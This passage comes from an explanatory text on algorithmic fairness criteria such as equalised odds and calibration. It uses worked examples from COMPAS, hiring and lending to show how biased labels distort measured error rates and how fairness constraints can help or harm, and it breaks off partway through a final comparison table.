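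Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same effect in the Broward County data. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and set the threshold at 25%. They then made the scores of Black defendants less and less informative until the false positive rates were equal. This reduced the chance that the score ranked a random Black reoffender above a random Black non-reoffender from 76% to 57%, where 50% would be pure guessing. The original figure for white defendants was 75%, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants was not a sign of poorer information about them. This weakens the argument of Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates encourages organisations to collect better data on the group that suffers more mistakes, at least when the requirement covers only one rate.

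The court could keep its information and set a separate detention threshold for each group. In Broward County, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to set thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper gives these figures the other way round, but it also states that white defendants would face the stricter standard, which fits only this order.) This could leave both groups worse off. The court would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some Black defendants whose risk was too high. Black communities would bear much of the harm from those releases, since most violence happens between people who know each other.

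Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure how far a classifier departs from a single standard as the share of people it treats differently than one threshold on true risk would. The court's equalised odds rule treats 236 of 2,000 people differently, or 12%. On simulated data and two real datasets, the share rose as they gave more weight to a constraint such as output parity or equal false discovery rates. They warn that a classifier with parity between races may particularly disadvantage women of the favoured race. Their measure needs each person's true risk, which is rarely available.

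The argument for a single threshold has weak points too. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the harm from a decision may differ between people. For example, if detaining members of Group 1 does more damage to their families, a higher threshold for them could be right. A decision may also affect people other than the defendant. A person's risk is always relative to the information in the score. The gap in error rates depends on the court's uncertainty as well as on the base rates, and the court can sometimes reduce its uncertainty.

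Calibration doesn't guarantee a single standard either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and bases its risk scores only on postcode. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank ignores income and credit history, so it can refuse reliable Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

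### Identical statistics, different causes

An auditor cannot tell from the counts of groups, decisions and labels whether unequal error rates came from a single standard. A court that applied a single standard and one that did not could both have produced the table at the start of this section.

Court A detains everyone without a steady job. In both groups, the risk of reoffending is 60% for people without a steady job and 10% for people with one, but more members of Group 1 lack one. Court B grades the evidence about each defendant's conduct as strong, medium or weak. Among people with the same label, the grades have the same distribution in both groups.

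| Evidence | Group 1, would reoffend | Group 1, would not | Group 2, would reoffend | Group 2, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 210 | 65 | 120 | 80 |
| Medium | 90 | 135 | 51 | 166 |
| Weak | 50 | 450 | 29 | 554 |

Court B detains members of Group 1 on strong or medium evidence, but members of Group 2 only on strong evidence. Under this rule, it detains 300 people who would reoffend and 200 who would not in Group 1, and 120 who would reoffend and 80 who would not in Group 2. Court A detains the same numbers, so the two courts have identical confusion matrices even though Court A ignores group membership and Court B openly applies a double standard.

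Hardt and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the two situations have the same statistics even though each has the best possible score. Let the group A and the label Y each be +1 or −1, with half the population in each group.

In the first situation, group membership affects the label directly. The odds of a positive label are e^(2A), so 88% of one group and 12% of the other have positive labels. A feature X₂, such as a driving record, equals Y plus standard normal noise, so it depends on the group only through the label. By Bayes' rule, observing X₂ multiplies the odds by e^(2X₂) to give e^(2(A + X₂)). The best score is therefore R = A + X₂, which uses group membership.

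In the second situation, group membership A affects a feature X₃, such as income, and the odds of a positive label are e^(2X₃) in every group. The best score is R = X₃, which does not use group membership. Within each group, X₃ follows a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on A + 1 with weight 1/(1 + e^(−2A)) and one centred on A − 1 with the remaining weight.

The score has the same distribution within each group in both situations. In the first, R is A + Y plus noise, so it is centred on A + 1 for people with positive labels and on A − 1 for the rest. The shares of positives and negatives match the mixture weights in the second. The odds of a positive label given R are also e^(2R) in both. Since each group is the same size in both situations, the joint distribution of group, score and label is identical, and no test that uses only these three variables can distinguish the situations.

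The corrected score R − A also satisfies equalised odds in both cases, but the correction has opposite meanings. In the first case, subtracting A removes group membership from the score and leaves only the driving record. In the second, it adds group membership to a score that had depended only on income. Seeing the features does not help unless the auditor knows what they mean or can make assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat their criterion as a way to find problems that need investigation. They do not take passing it as proof of fairness or failing it as proof of unfairness.

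### Whether the gap is itself unfair

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that unequal error rates do not make a procedure unfair when everything about it is known. He considers eleven statistical criteria, including equal false positive and false negative rates, and claims that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all of them except calibration.

His counterexample involves coin flips. Suppose that everybody holds a coin with a known bias and an algorithm predicts heads for every coin whose chance of heads is above 50%. No algorithm could do better, and it seems hard to call this one unfair to anybody. Let Group 1 hold 500 coins that land heads 10% of the time and 500 that do so 60% of the time, as in the court example. Now let Group 2 hold 700 coins at 20% and 300 at 70%, so that the base rate is 35% in both groups. The expected false positive rates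 are 31% and 14%, the false negative rates are 14% and 40%, and the predictions of heads are right 60% and 70% of the time. With these numbers the algorithm violates all ten of the other criteria, although the base rates are equal. (This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, under which equal base rates make it possible to meet their conditions but do not guarantee it.)

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, which holds that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. A coin's bias is a fact about that coin, and nobody can learn more about how it will land. But a defendant's 60% risk is a fact about how often people with similar records reoffended, and the court might have learned more about this defendant if it had tried. Hedden's example therefore seems to show that not every fair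 prediction needs equal error rates, though it is less convincing about predictions whose uncertainty depends on what an organisation chose to find out.

Any predictive procedure exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, holds that a fair one gives proper weight to each person's interests by choosing the right threshold. If the court detains a defendant with a 60% risk of reoffending, there is a 40% chance that the detention is needless, whichever group the defendant belongs to. The false positive rate does not measure the risk that the court imposes on any particular defendant, given what it knows. To equalise the rate across groups, the court would have to detain some people and release others who were equally likely to reoffend.

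Long also considers using the same scores to decide who receives money. Suppose the court in the example gave a cash grant to everyone it flagged. Group 1's higher false positive rate would then mean that more of its members got a grant they did not need. Equalising the rates would mean a higher threshold for Group 1, the group with more people at high risk, and it would be odd if fairness required that. But defenders of equal error rates can answer that the rate to equalise depends on the decision, and that for a grant it would be the false negative rate.

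Long goes too far in claiming that a calibrated score with a single threshold always gives the group with the higher base rate a higher false positive rate. A group of 1,000 people who all had a 45% risk would have a higher base rate than Group 1, but the court would flag none of them, so the group's false positive rate would be zero. False positive rates depend on the whole distribution of risk in each group, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain.

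Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. Whether this principle supports equal error rates depends on what those features are. If only actual reoffending can justify detention, then defendants who would not reoffend are equal in the relevant respect, and it is unfair that their chance of detention is 31% in one group and 10% in the other. The principle then supports equalised odds. If a high risk on the available evidence is enough, then people with a 60% risk are equal in the relevant respect, and the principle supports a single threshold, which treats them all alike.

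This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and the answer may differ between decisions. The case for equal error rates looks stronger when the label records a present fact, such as a weapon, a disease or a qualification, than when it records future behaviour. A pedestrian is either carrying a weapon or not when an officer stops them, and an unarmed pedestrian can reasonably object that unarmed people in another group are searched less often. Whether a defendant will reoffend may not be settled when the court decides, even in the defendant's own mind, and it is harder to claim equal treatment on the basis of something that has not happened yet.

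Even on the first view, equalising error rates can be a poor remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones. A defendant whom the court detains needlessly has a non-comparative complaint, however the court treats other groups. The court could equalise its false positive rates at 31% by detaining another 185 low-risk people from Group 2, of whom 166 would not reoffend. This would leave nobody in Group 1 better off and would give those 166 people a non-comparative complaint.

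Unequal error rates might still be evidence that something else is unfair, as Hedden allows. He reports that Hellman, a legal scholar, takes a similar view of the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A large difference in this ratio between groups could mean that the court is cautious about one group and lenient towards the other. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. But the difference is even larger in the court example, where the ratio is 2.2 for Group 1 and 0.25 for Group 2, although the court weighs the two mistakes the same way for everyone.

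A gap in error rates is evidence of unfair treatment only if unfair treatment would make it more likely. When two groups have similar distributions of risk, a single standard would give them similar error rates, so a large gap is a good reason to suspect a double standard or much poorer information about one group. When the distributions differ, an auditor should first work out what gap a single standard would produce. In the example, a single standard would produce error rates of 31% and 10%, so finding those rates would be no reason for suspicion, whereas equal rates would suggest that the court was using different standards for the two groups.

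An auditor who does not know the distributions can compare people whom the court released but almost detained. If those from Group 1 reoffend less often than those from Group 2, the court has probably been stricter with Group 1. Identifying these close cases is difficult because it requires either the court's own scores or a good estimate of them.

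## How a classifier passes the test on discriminatory labels

The court examples assumed that every label was accurate. In practice, an auditor compares predictions with a record, so only a disagreement with the record counts as an error. If the record is wrong more often about one group than another (label bias), a classifier can repeat those mistakes and still have equal measured error rates.

Both papers that introduced the criterion make it conditional on reliable labels. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measurement of the outcome may be biased, and they want people who know the field to examine how an organisation defines the outcome and collects data on it. Zafar and colleagues recommend the criterion for settings where someone can check past decisions. But the formulas for the error rates work with any column of positive and negative labels, so an auditor gets a result whether or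 not the labels are reliable.

### Copying the record

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in each group are qualified. Past assessors judged everyone in Group A correctly but recorded 200 of the qualified people in Group B as unqualified. The employer now uses a classifier that reproduces the record exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified in fact | 500 | 500 |
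| Qualified according to the record | 500 | 300 |
| Selected by the classifier | 500 | 300 |
| Measured false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Measured false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| True false negative rate | 0% | 40% |

The classifier's predictions always match the recorded labels, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly. But it selects 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B, although the groups are equally qualified. The ratio of these rates is 60%, well below the four-fifths threshold. The classifier rejects 200 of the 500 qualified people in Group B and no qualified people in Group A.

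This undermines the main argument for the criterion, which is that it permits a perfect predictor. The argument is convincing when the label is the true outcome. But when the label is an assessor's opinion, a perfect predictor reproduces that opinion and passes the test however prejudiced the assessor was. If the assessors had marked down 490 of Group B's qualified members instead of 200, the classifier would select 1% of the group and still have no measured errors.

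A classifier that recognised every qualified applicant would fail the test. It would select all 500 qualified people in Group B, including the 200 recorded as unqualified, so its measured false positive rate would be 29% in Group B (200 of 700) and zero in Group A. An auditor who trusted the record would conclude that the classifier was too lenient towards Group B.

### Adding the classifier's own mistakes

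Few classifiers match their labels perfectly. The employer's classifier would still satisfy equalised odds if, measured against the record, it had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

In Group A, where the labels are right, the classifier selects 400 qualified people and 100 unqualified ones. In Group B, it selects 240 of the 300 people recorded as qualified and 140 of the other 700. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 76%, so the employer still fails the four-fifths rule. This gap comes entirely from the assessors' mistakes, whereas the similar gap in the earlier lending example came from a real difference in repayment.

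The true error rates in Group B depend on how many of the 200 mislabelled people are among the 140.

| Mislabelled people selected | True positive rate in fact | False positive rate in fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 28% |
| 40 | 56% | 20% |
| 140 | 76% | 0% |

In the middle row, the classifier selects mislabelled people at the same rate as everyone else recorded as unqualified. In the top row, it rejects more of the qualified people in Group B than in Group A, and also accepts more of the unqualified ones. In the bottom row, it accepts 100 unqualified people from Group A and none from Group B, so Group B faces a much stricter standard.

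Even the best case falls short of Group A's 80%. To match it, the classifier would have to select 160 of the mislabelled people, but a measured false positive rate of 20% allows at most 140. If the assessors had marked down only 100 people, Group B's actual true positive rate could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, so a classifier that passed the test could even favour Group B's qualified members slightly.

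### How far the true rates can be from the measured ones

Fogliato and colleagues derive general formulas for this problem. Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the four cells of one group's confusion matrix, measured against the record and written as shares of the group. Let h be the share of the group who are hidden positives, meaning that their true outcome is positive but their label is negative, and let k be the share whom the classifier also selects. Then

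actual true positive rate = (TP + k) / (TP + FN + h)

actual false positive rate = (FP − k) / (FP + TN − h).

An auditor knows the four cells but not h or k. By assuming a value for h and trying the smallest and largest possible values of k, the auditor can find the range of possible error rates. If h is no larger than FP or TN, k can be anything from zero to h, and the actual false negative rate must lie between

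FN / (TP + FN + h) and (FN + h) / (TP + FN + h).

k is more limited when h is larger. In Group B, h is 0.20 but FP is only 0.14, so k cannot exceed 0.14. Without that limit, the formula would give 88% as the highest possible true positive rate instead of the correct 76%.

A group's actual true positive rate is a weighted average of the rate for positives in the record and the rate for hidden positives. For Group B, it is 60% of the measured rate plus 40% of the rate at which the classifier selects hidden positives. The measured rate is therefore too high whenever the classifier selects hidden positives at a lower rate than recorded ones. Fogliato and colleagues think it is unlikely to select them at a higher rate. This seems right for a classifier trained on the same record. If assessors tended to mark down graduates of a particular college, for example, the classifier would learn to do so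 too.

An exception arises when every positive member of a group is equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever their features, because the classifier then selects hidden and recorded positives at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues show that the measured true positive rate is correct in this case, so a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true ones. This is a strength of the weaker criterion, but the condition may not hold. A prejudiced assessor may be more likely to reject borderline candidates than outstanding ones, and the classifier will probably also give borderline candidates lower scores.

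The measured false positive rate, however, can change when assessors mark down qualified people at random. Suppose a classifier selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups, but assessors have wrongly recorded 200 randomly chosen qualified members of Group B as unqualified. The classifier selects 160 of those 200 and 100 of the 500 people who are actually unqualified. Its measured false positive rate in Group B is therefore 260 of 700, or 37%, compared with 20% in Group A. The classifier fails equalised odds on the recorded labels even though its actual error rates are the same in both groups.

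This problem can arise even when assessors overlook qualified people at the same rate in both groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 contain 600 and 300 qualified people, and assessors overlook a random 10% of the qualified people in each. A classifier with a measured true positive rate of 80% and a measured false positive rate of 20% in both groups would have actual false positive rates of 11% in the first group and 17% in the second. The first group has more overlooked qualified people, so more of its apparent false positives are correct decisions.

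An auditor therefore cannot tell from measured error rates alone whether the true error rates are equal, and equal measured rates do not prevent disparate impact. To draw conclusions about either, the auditor needs to know something about how the labels came to be wrong, which the confusion matrices do not contain.

### Judgement, detection and the wrong target

The assessors in the example looked at qualified people and misjudged them. This can happen whenever the label is a past decision, such as whether a recruiter hired someone or a loan officer approved an application. An employer could check for biased judgement by asking new assessors to review a sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' group or the original decision.

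Records can also be biased because an outcome is recorded only if someone detects it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of crime data, where police tend to focus on poorer neighbourhoods, and medical data, where poor care and barriers to access leave illnesses undiagnosed. A negative label may then mean only that nobody looked for the outcome. If a hospital's classifier misses the same ill patients that its doctors missed, those patients count as true negatives.

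Lending has an extreme form of this problem, because a bank never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that 500 applicants in each group would repay, and the bank lends to 400 of them in Group A but only 240 in Group B. To calculate error rates, it has to estimate how many of the others would have repaid. It estimates 100 in Group A, which is right, and 60 in Group B, where the correct number is 260. The measured true positive rate is then 80% in both groups (400 of 500 and 240 of 300), but the real rate in Group B is 48%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the general relation:

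measured true positive rate = actual true positive rate × (actual positives / recorded positives).

For Group B, this is 48% × 500/300 = 80%. Equal measured rates imply equal real rates only if the last factor is the same for both groups. The bank cannot check whether it is without knowing what the people it refused would have done.

A label can also be recorded accurately but measure the wrong thing. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, a later version of their paper discussed above, give the example of a university that wants to admit students who will succeed. Success is too vague to record, so the university uses graduation within six years as the label. A student who takes seven years because of a job may still have succeeded. If students from one group are more likely to need a job, the label will underestimate that group's success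 even if the university records every graduation date correctly, because graduating within six years is a poor proxy for success.

Rearrest, the usual label for reoffending, can have all of these faults. Police do not detect every offence, officers use judgement when deciding whom to arrest, and an arrest for a minor offence may be a poor proxy if the court mainly cares about violence. The group with wrong labels also need not be the disadvantaged one. Being labelled as rearrested counts against a defendant, so if police overlook more offences by white people, white defendants' labels are too favourable.

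### COMPAS with hidden reoffenders

Fogliato and colleagues applied their formulas to the dispute over COMPAS, asking what the error rates would be if Black and white defendants had actually reoffended equally often. Some people had taken the impossibility theorems to mean that the unequal error rates were just a consequence of the difference in rearrest rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants).

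They assumed that the Black defendants' labels were right and that another 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught. That would be about 294 people, or nearly a quarter of all white reoffenders. The table applies their formulas to ProPublica's counts in scenarios that differ in how many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS had rated as higher risk.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Higher-risk ratings that were right |
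|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as measured | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White defendants, 0% of hidden reoffenders rated higher risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White defendants, 40% rated higher risk | 19% | 51% | 73% |
| White defendants, 100% rated higher risk | 5% | 37% | 94% |

In every scenario, Black defendants still have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. The gap in false positive rates is smaller than ProPublica measured only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as higher-risk, and the gap in false negative rates is smaller only if it rated more than 52% of them that way. At least one gap must therefore be larger than measured, and both are larger if the share is between 23% and 52%.

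That middle range seems the most plausible. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 52% of the white defendants who were rearrested and 23% of those who were not, and hidden reoffenders probably resemble a mixture of these two groups. If so, different rates of reoffending cannot explain the unequal errors, because those rates are the same in this scenario.

Northpointe's defence would also be weaker. If COMPAS had rated 40% of the hidden reoffenders as higher risk, that rating would have been right for 73% of the white defendants who received it but only 63% of the Black defendants who did. White defendants would in effect have needed to be more dangerous to get the same rating. The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is fragile too. Adding 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would make a standard statistical test reject calibration, although they would be unlikely to all have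 the same score.

Label bias can also make a fair classifier look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. This apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 white offenders, only 7% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being caught and their scores followed a suitable pattern.

The COMPAS scenario is hypothetical, and the actual amount of label bias is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues report strong evidence of unequal enforcement for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor. The calculation also assumes that police never arrest innocent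 people and that no Black reoffender escaped arrest. If some reoffenders in both groups escaped arrest, the gap in false negative rates could move in either direction, depending on how many there were in each group and how COMPAS had rated them.

Statistical methods cannot easily determine what share of reoffenders the record misses. Fogliato and colleagues tried two existing estimators. For white defendants, one gave estimates between 12% and 18%, depending on the model, and the other gave 54% or 55%. Each estimator relies on an assumption that is unlikely to hold, such as that the features completely determine who reoffends. Fogliato and colleagues therefore prefer to calculate a range of results for different amounts of label bias.

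### Experiments with labels made wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure the true error rates by starting with labels they trust and corrupting some of them. Ceccon and colleagues did this with seven datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, trained classifiers without any fairness constraint, and tested them on the original labels. The table shows how much higher the advantaged group's true positive rate was, in percentage points. The last column shows how well the other features predict group membership, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

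| Task and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | Group revealed by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 48 | 100% |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
| COMPAS data, white and Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 15 | 69% |

When the features reveal a person's group, a classifier can learn from the wrong labels to make fewer positive predictions for the mislabeled group alone. When the features don't reveal it, the classifier tends to make fewer positive predictions for everyone. On the employment task, the true positive rate fell for white people as well, which kept the gap between groups small. Nearly equal error rates can therefore mean that biased labels have made a classifier too strict with both groups. None of the changes on the employment task or the COMPAS data was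 statistically significant.

Ceccon and colleagues also found that label bias generally mattered more than having too little data about a group. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether had little effect on most of the gaps. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving it out often produced a smaller gap than including it.

These experiments understate the difficulty of an audit in two ways. First, the labels treated as correct may be biased, since those in the COMPAS data still record rearrests. Second, the researchers randomly chose which labels to change. The result of Fogliato and colleagues implies that an auditor whose test labels were corrupted in the same way would have measured about the right gap in true positive rates, but real assessors and police officers are unlikely to make mistakes at random.

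Other patterns of wrong labels can hide a growing gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of models that mark out regions of an image and are scored by how much those regions overlap the labeled ones. On photographs of celebrities, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between two subgroups from 11.4% to 10.0%. Measured against clean labels, the gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The corrupted labels exaggerated the gap at 50% corruption and understated it at 75%. Because of this "biased ruler effect", as the paper calls it, an auditor cannot apply a fixed correction to the measured gap.

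### What you see is what you get

An auditor usually cannot observe the true outcomes, so the choice of test depends on an assumption about them. Yeom and Tschantz compare two assumptions from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues. "What you see is what you get" means that everyone's label matches their true outcome. "We're all equal" means that the true outcome is statistically independent of group membership, so the groups have the same true base rate even if their labels show different rates.

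Yeom and Tschantz match each assumption to the test that prevents disparity amplification and still permits a perfect predictor when that assumption holds. They match "what you see is what you get" to equalised odds and "we're all equal" to output parity.

They also prove that equalised odds can allow disparity amplification when "what you see is what you get" is false. In the hiring example, the true gap between the groups is zero, but the gap in selection rates is 20 points for the classifier that copies the record and 12 points for the imperfect one. The perfect predictor, which recognises every qualified applicant, fails equalised odds.

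The two assumptions can both be true, and then the groups also have equal base rates in the record. They can also both be false, which is probably the most common case. In the hiring example, the record lists 500 qualified people in Group A and 300 in Group B, but the employer cannot tell from it which assumptions hold. If the record is accurate, a classifier that copies it classifies everyone correctly, but if the groups are actually equal, the same classifier wrongly rejects 200 people.

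Either assumption can do harm if it is wrong. Suppose that half of the 20-point gap in the record is real, so that 400 people in Group B are qualified. An employer that insisted on equal selection rates would misjudge at least 5% of people, averaged over the two groups, even with perfect information about every applicant. An employer that trusted the record and copied it would also misjudge 5% on average, but all of its errors would fall on Group B, where it would reject 100 of the 400 qualified people.

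An auditor can make different assumptions about different labels in a dataset. Evidence cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that arrests for violent crime reflect offending about equally well for both races, while arrests for drug crime do not. If so, equal error rates are stronger evidence of fairness for a classifier that predicts violent rearrest than for one that predicts rearrest for any offence.

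## When enforcing the criterion on biased data helps and when it harms

Enforcing equal error rates on biased labels can build the bias into a classifier, because such labels can hide its errors. But the constraint can also undo the bias and give a classifier that is more accurate about true outcomes than one trained without it. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that the constraint can help in this way for equal opportunity, the weaker criterion that equalises only true positive rates.

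### How a constraint can correct the labels

In their model, Group A's records are accurate and Group B's are biased. The best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and makes random errors on the same share η (eta) of each, so the groups have equal true base rates. Some of Group B's positives are then randomly left out of the training data or mislabeled as negative, regardless of their features.

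Suppose an employer has records of 3,000 applicants from Group A and 1,000 from Group B. In each group, half the applicants are qualified, and the best classifier selects half and misclassifies 20%. Past assessors recorded half of Group B's qualified people as unqualified.

| | Group A, recorded as qualified | Group A, recorded as unqualified | Group B, recorded as qualified | Group B, recorded as unqualified |
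|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier selects | 1,200 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Best classifier rejects | 300 | 1,200 | 50 | 450 |

An algorithm that only minimises mistakes against this record will reject everyone in Group B, because even among the 500 applicants it should select, 300 have negative labels and 200 have positive ones. Rejecting the whole group makes 250 mistakes against the record, while the best classifier makes 350. Measured against the correct labels, however, rejecting the whole group makes 500 mistakes and the best classifier makes about 200.

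Now suppose the employer also requires equal true positive rates, measured on the same biased record. The best classifier meets this requirement, with a rate of 80% in both Group A (1,200 of 1,500) and Group B (200 of 250). Rejecting all of Group B gives that group a rate of zero, so the employer would have to reject all of Group A as well. Judged by the record, that would produce 1,750 mistakes, compared with 950 for the best classifier.

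Blum and Stangl prove that the best classifier makes the fewest recorded mistakes of any that satisfy the constraint, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₊ × (1 − 2ν) − η × β₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₋ − η × β₊ × (1 − 2ν)] > 0.

Here r is Group B's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ are the shares of its positives and negatives that remain in the data, and ν (nu) is the share of the remaining positives that get a negative label. In words, across both groups combined, positive labels must outnumber negative ones among the people the best classifier selects, and negative labels must outnumber positive ones among those it rejects. In the example, the people selected have 1,400 positive labels and 600 negative ones, and those rejected have 1,650 negative labels and 350 positive ones.

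Enforcing the criterion thus works because Group A's correct labels outnumber Group B's wrong ones, and it works best when Group B is small. If Group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold however many of its positives are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain. But suppose the groups had 2,000 applicants each and the assessors had marked down 90% of Group B's qualified people. The applicants selected by the best classifier would then have 880 positive labels and 1,120 negative ones, so the constrained algorithm would reject all 4,000 applicants.

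### Why equalised odds does worse

Recording some positives as negatives at random leaves the measured true positive rate unchanged but distorts the measured false positive rate. In this example, the best classifier selects 300 of Group B's 750 recorded negatives, a measured false positive rate of 40%, compared with 20% in Group A. It fails equalised odds on the recorded data, so an algorithm that enforces equalised odds on that data cannot return it.

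If half of Group B's qualified people had instead been missing from the data, the measured false positive rate would be 20% in both groups, and equalised odds would work as well as equal opportunity.

Output parity has the opposite pattern. Changing a label does not change whom the classifier selects, so the best classifier still selects half of each group. When qualified people are missing from the data, it selects only 40% of those who remain in Group B (300 of 750). Blum and Stangl dismiss output parity altogether, but their counterexample involves missing people rather than changed labels. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove conditions under which output parity also finds the best classifier, and the employer with mislabelled applicants meets them. Their conditions also allow for missing qualified people, which is hard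 to reconcile with Blum and Stangl's counterexample.

### How far the result extends

Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also relax the assumption that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. If its chance of error varies from person to person but stays below some limit under one half, the conditions are still sufficient with that limit in place of η.

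Real populations also contain people whose chance of being qualified is close to 50%, and a small shift in the threshold changes the decisions about them. Sharma and Deshpande therefore consider a classifier that can decline to decide, for a fixed penalty, and leave uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the best such classifier has equal true positive rates among the people it decides about. Under the same two conditions, the constrained classifier then agrees with it about all of those people, so the bias can affect only the uncertain cases.

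They also study bias that acts repeatedly. In the version of the example with two equal groups, suppose each round of assessment gives a negative label to 40% of Group B's remaining positives. Enforcing equal opportunity still yields the best classifier after two rounds, but after the third it leads the employer to reject everyone.

The assumption of equal base rates is harder to relax. If the best classifier selected 30% of Group B instead of 50%, and was still wrong about 20%, its true positive rate there would be 63%, and the constraint would rule it out even with perfect labels. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption by pointing to crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

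The assessors' mistakes also have to be random. If the assessors mostly overlooked borderline candidates, the best classifier's measured true positive rate in Group B would be above 80%, and the constraint would push the employer to select fewer people from Group B or more from Group A. The proofs also ignore errors from limited data, and Sharma and Deshpande say that models this simple cannot truthfully represent historical and social bias. The theorem is probably much stronger evidence that a constraint can help than that it will.

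### Harm to the group with correct labels

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. Suppose an employer can tell exactly who is qualified, and each group has 1,000 people, half of them qualified. Group A's labels are right, but a random 30% of Group B's are wrong, among qualified and unqualified people alike.

Group B's 500 recorded positives now consist of 350 qualified people and 150 unqualified ones. A perfect classifier selects only the 350, so its measured true positive rate is 70% in Group B and 100% in Group A. The employer can equalise the rates only by selecting unqualified people from Group B or rejecting qualified people from Group A. The second option produces fewer errors as measured by the recorded labels, so the algorithm rejects 150 of Group A's 500 qualified members, although it would have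 classified everyone correctly without the constraint.

The result is worse if the classifier cannot treat the groups differently. Wang and colleagues consider two groups that are identical except that one has labels with random errors in both directions. In that group, the measured true positive rate is an average of the actual true and false positive rates, because some recorded positives are actually negatives. In the other group, the measured rate is the actual true positive rate. The two measured rates can be equal only if the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless.

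The direction of the labelling mistakes matters more than whether they are uniform across groups. Wang and colleagues describe the favourable result as one about uniform noise, but in Blum and Stangl's model, too, only one group has wrong labels. The assessors in that model never give an unqualified person a positive label, so the measured true positive rate can be trusted. An employer that wants to enforce equal opportunity should therefore check for undeserved positive labels first.

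Wang and colleagues tested the effect on Adult, a standard US census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They flipped a random 30% of the women's training labels and left the men's unchanged. They trained one classifier without a constraint and another constrained to have equal true positive rates, using the auditor-and-learner method.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
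|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The accuracy figures make sense only if a positive prediction means a low income. The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from about five percentage points to two, but it also raised the share of high-earning men misclassified as low earners from 47% to 84%, even though the men's labels were unaltered. Labeling everyone a low earner would have been correct for roughly 69% of the men and 89% of the women. The constrained classifier was barely more accurate than that for men and slightly less accurate for women.

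The comparison does not show how much of the damage came from the wrong labels, because it does not include a classifier trained with the same constraint on correct labels. A related test does show this, but for equalised odds. When 30% of the women's labels were flipped, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.4% and the true gap in error rates grew from 0.5 to 7.2 points, so the wrong labels harmed fairness more than accuracy in that test.

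### Which criterion survives which fault

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) compare the criteria more systematically in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. In their model, a firm uses biased data to set a score threshold for each group, subject to one of the criteria. They ask whether the thresholds still satisfy that criterion on the true data.

| Fault in the data | Output parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
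|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the disadvantaged group's positives have negative labels | holds | holds | fails |
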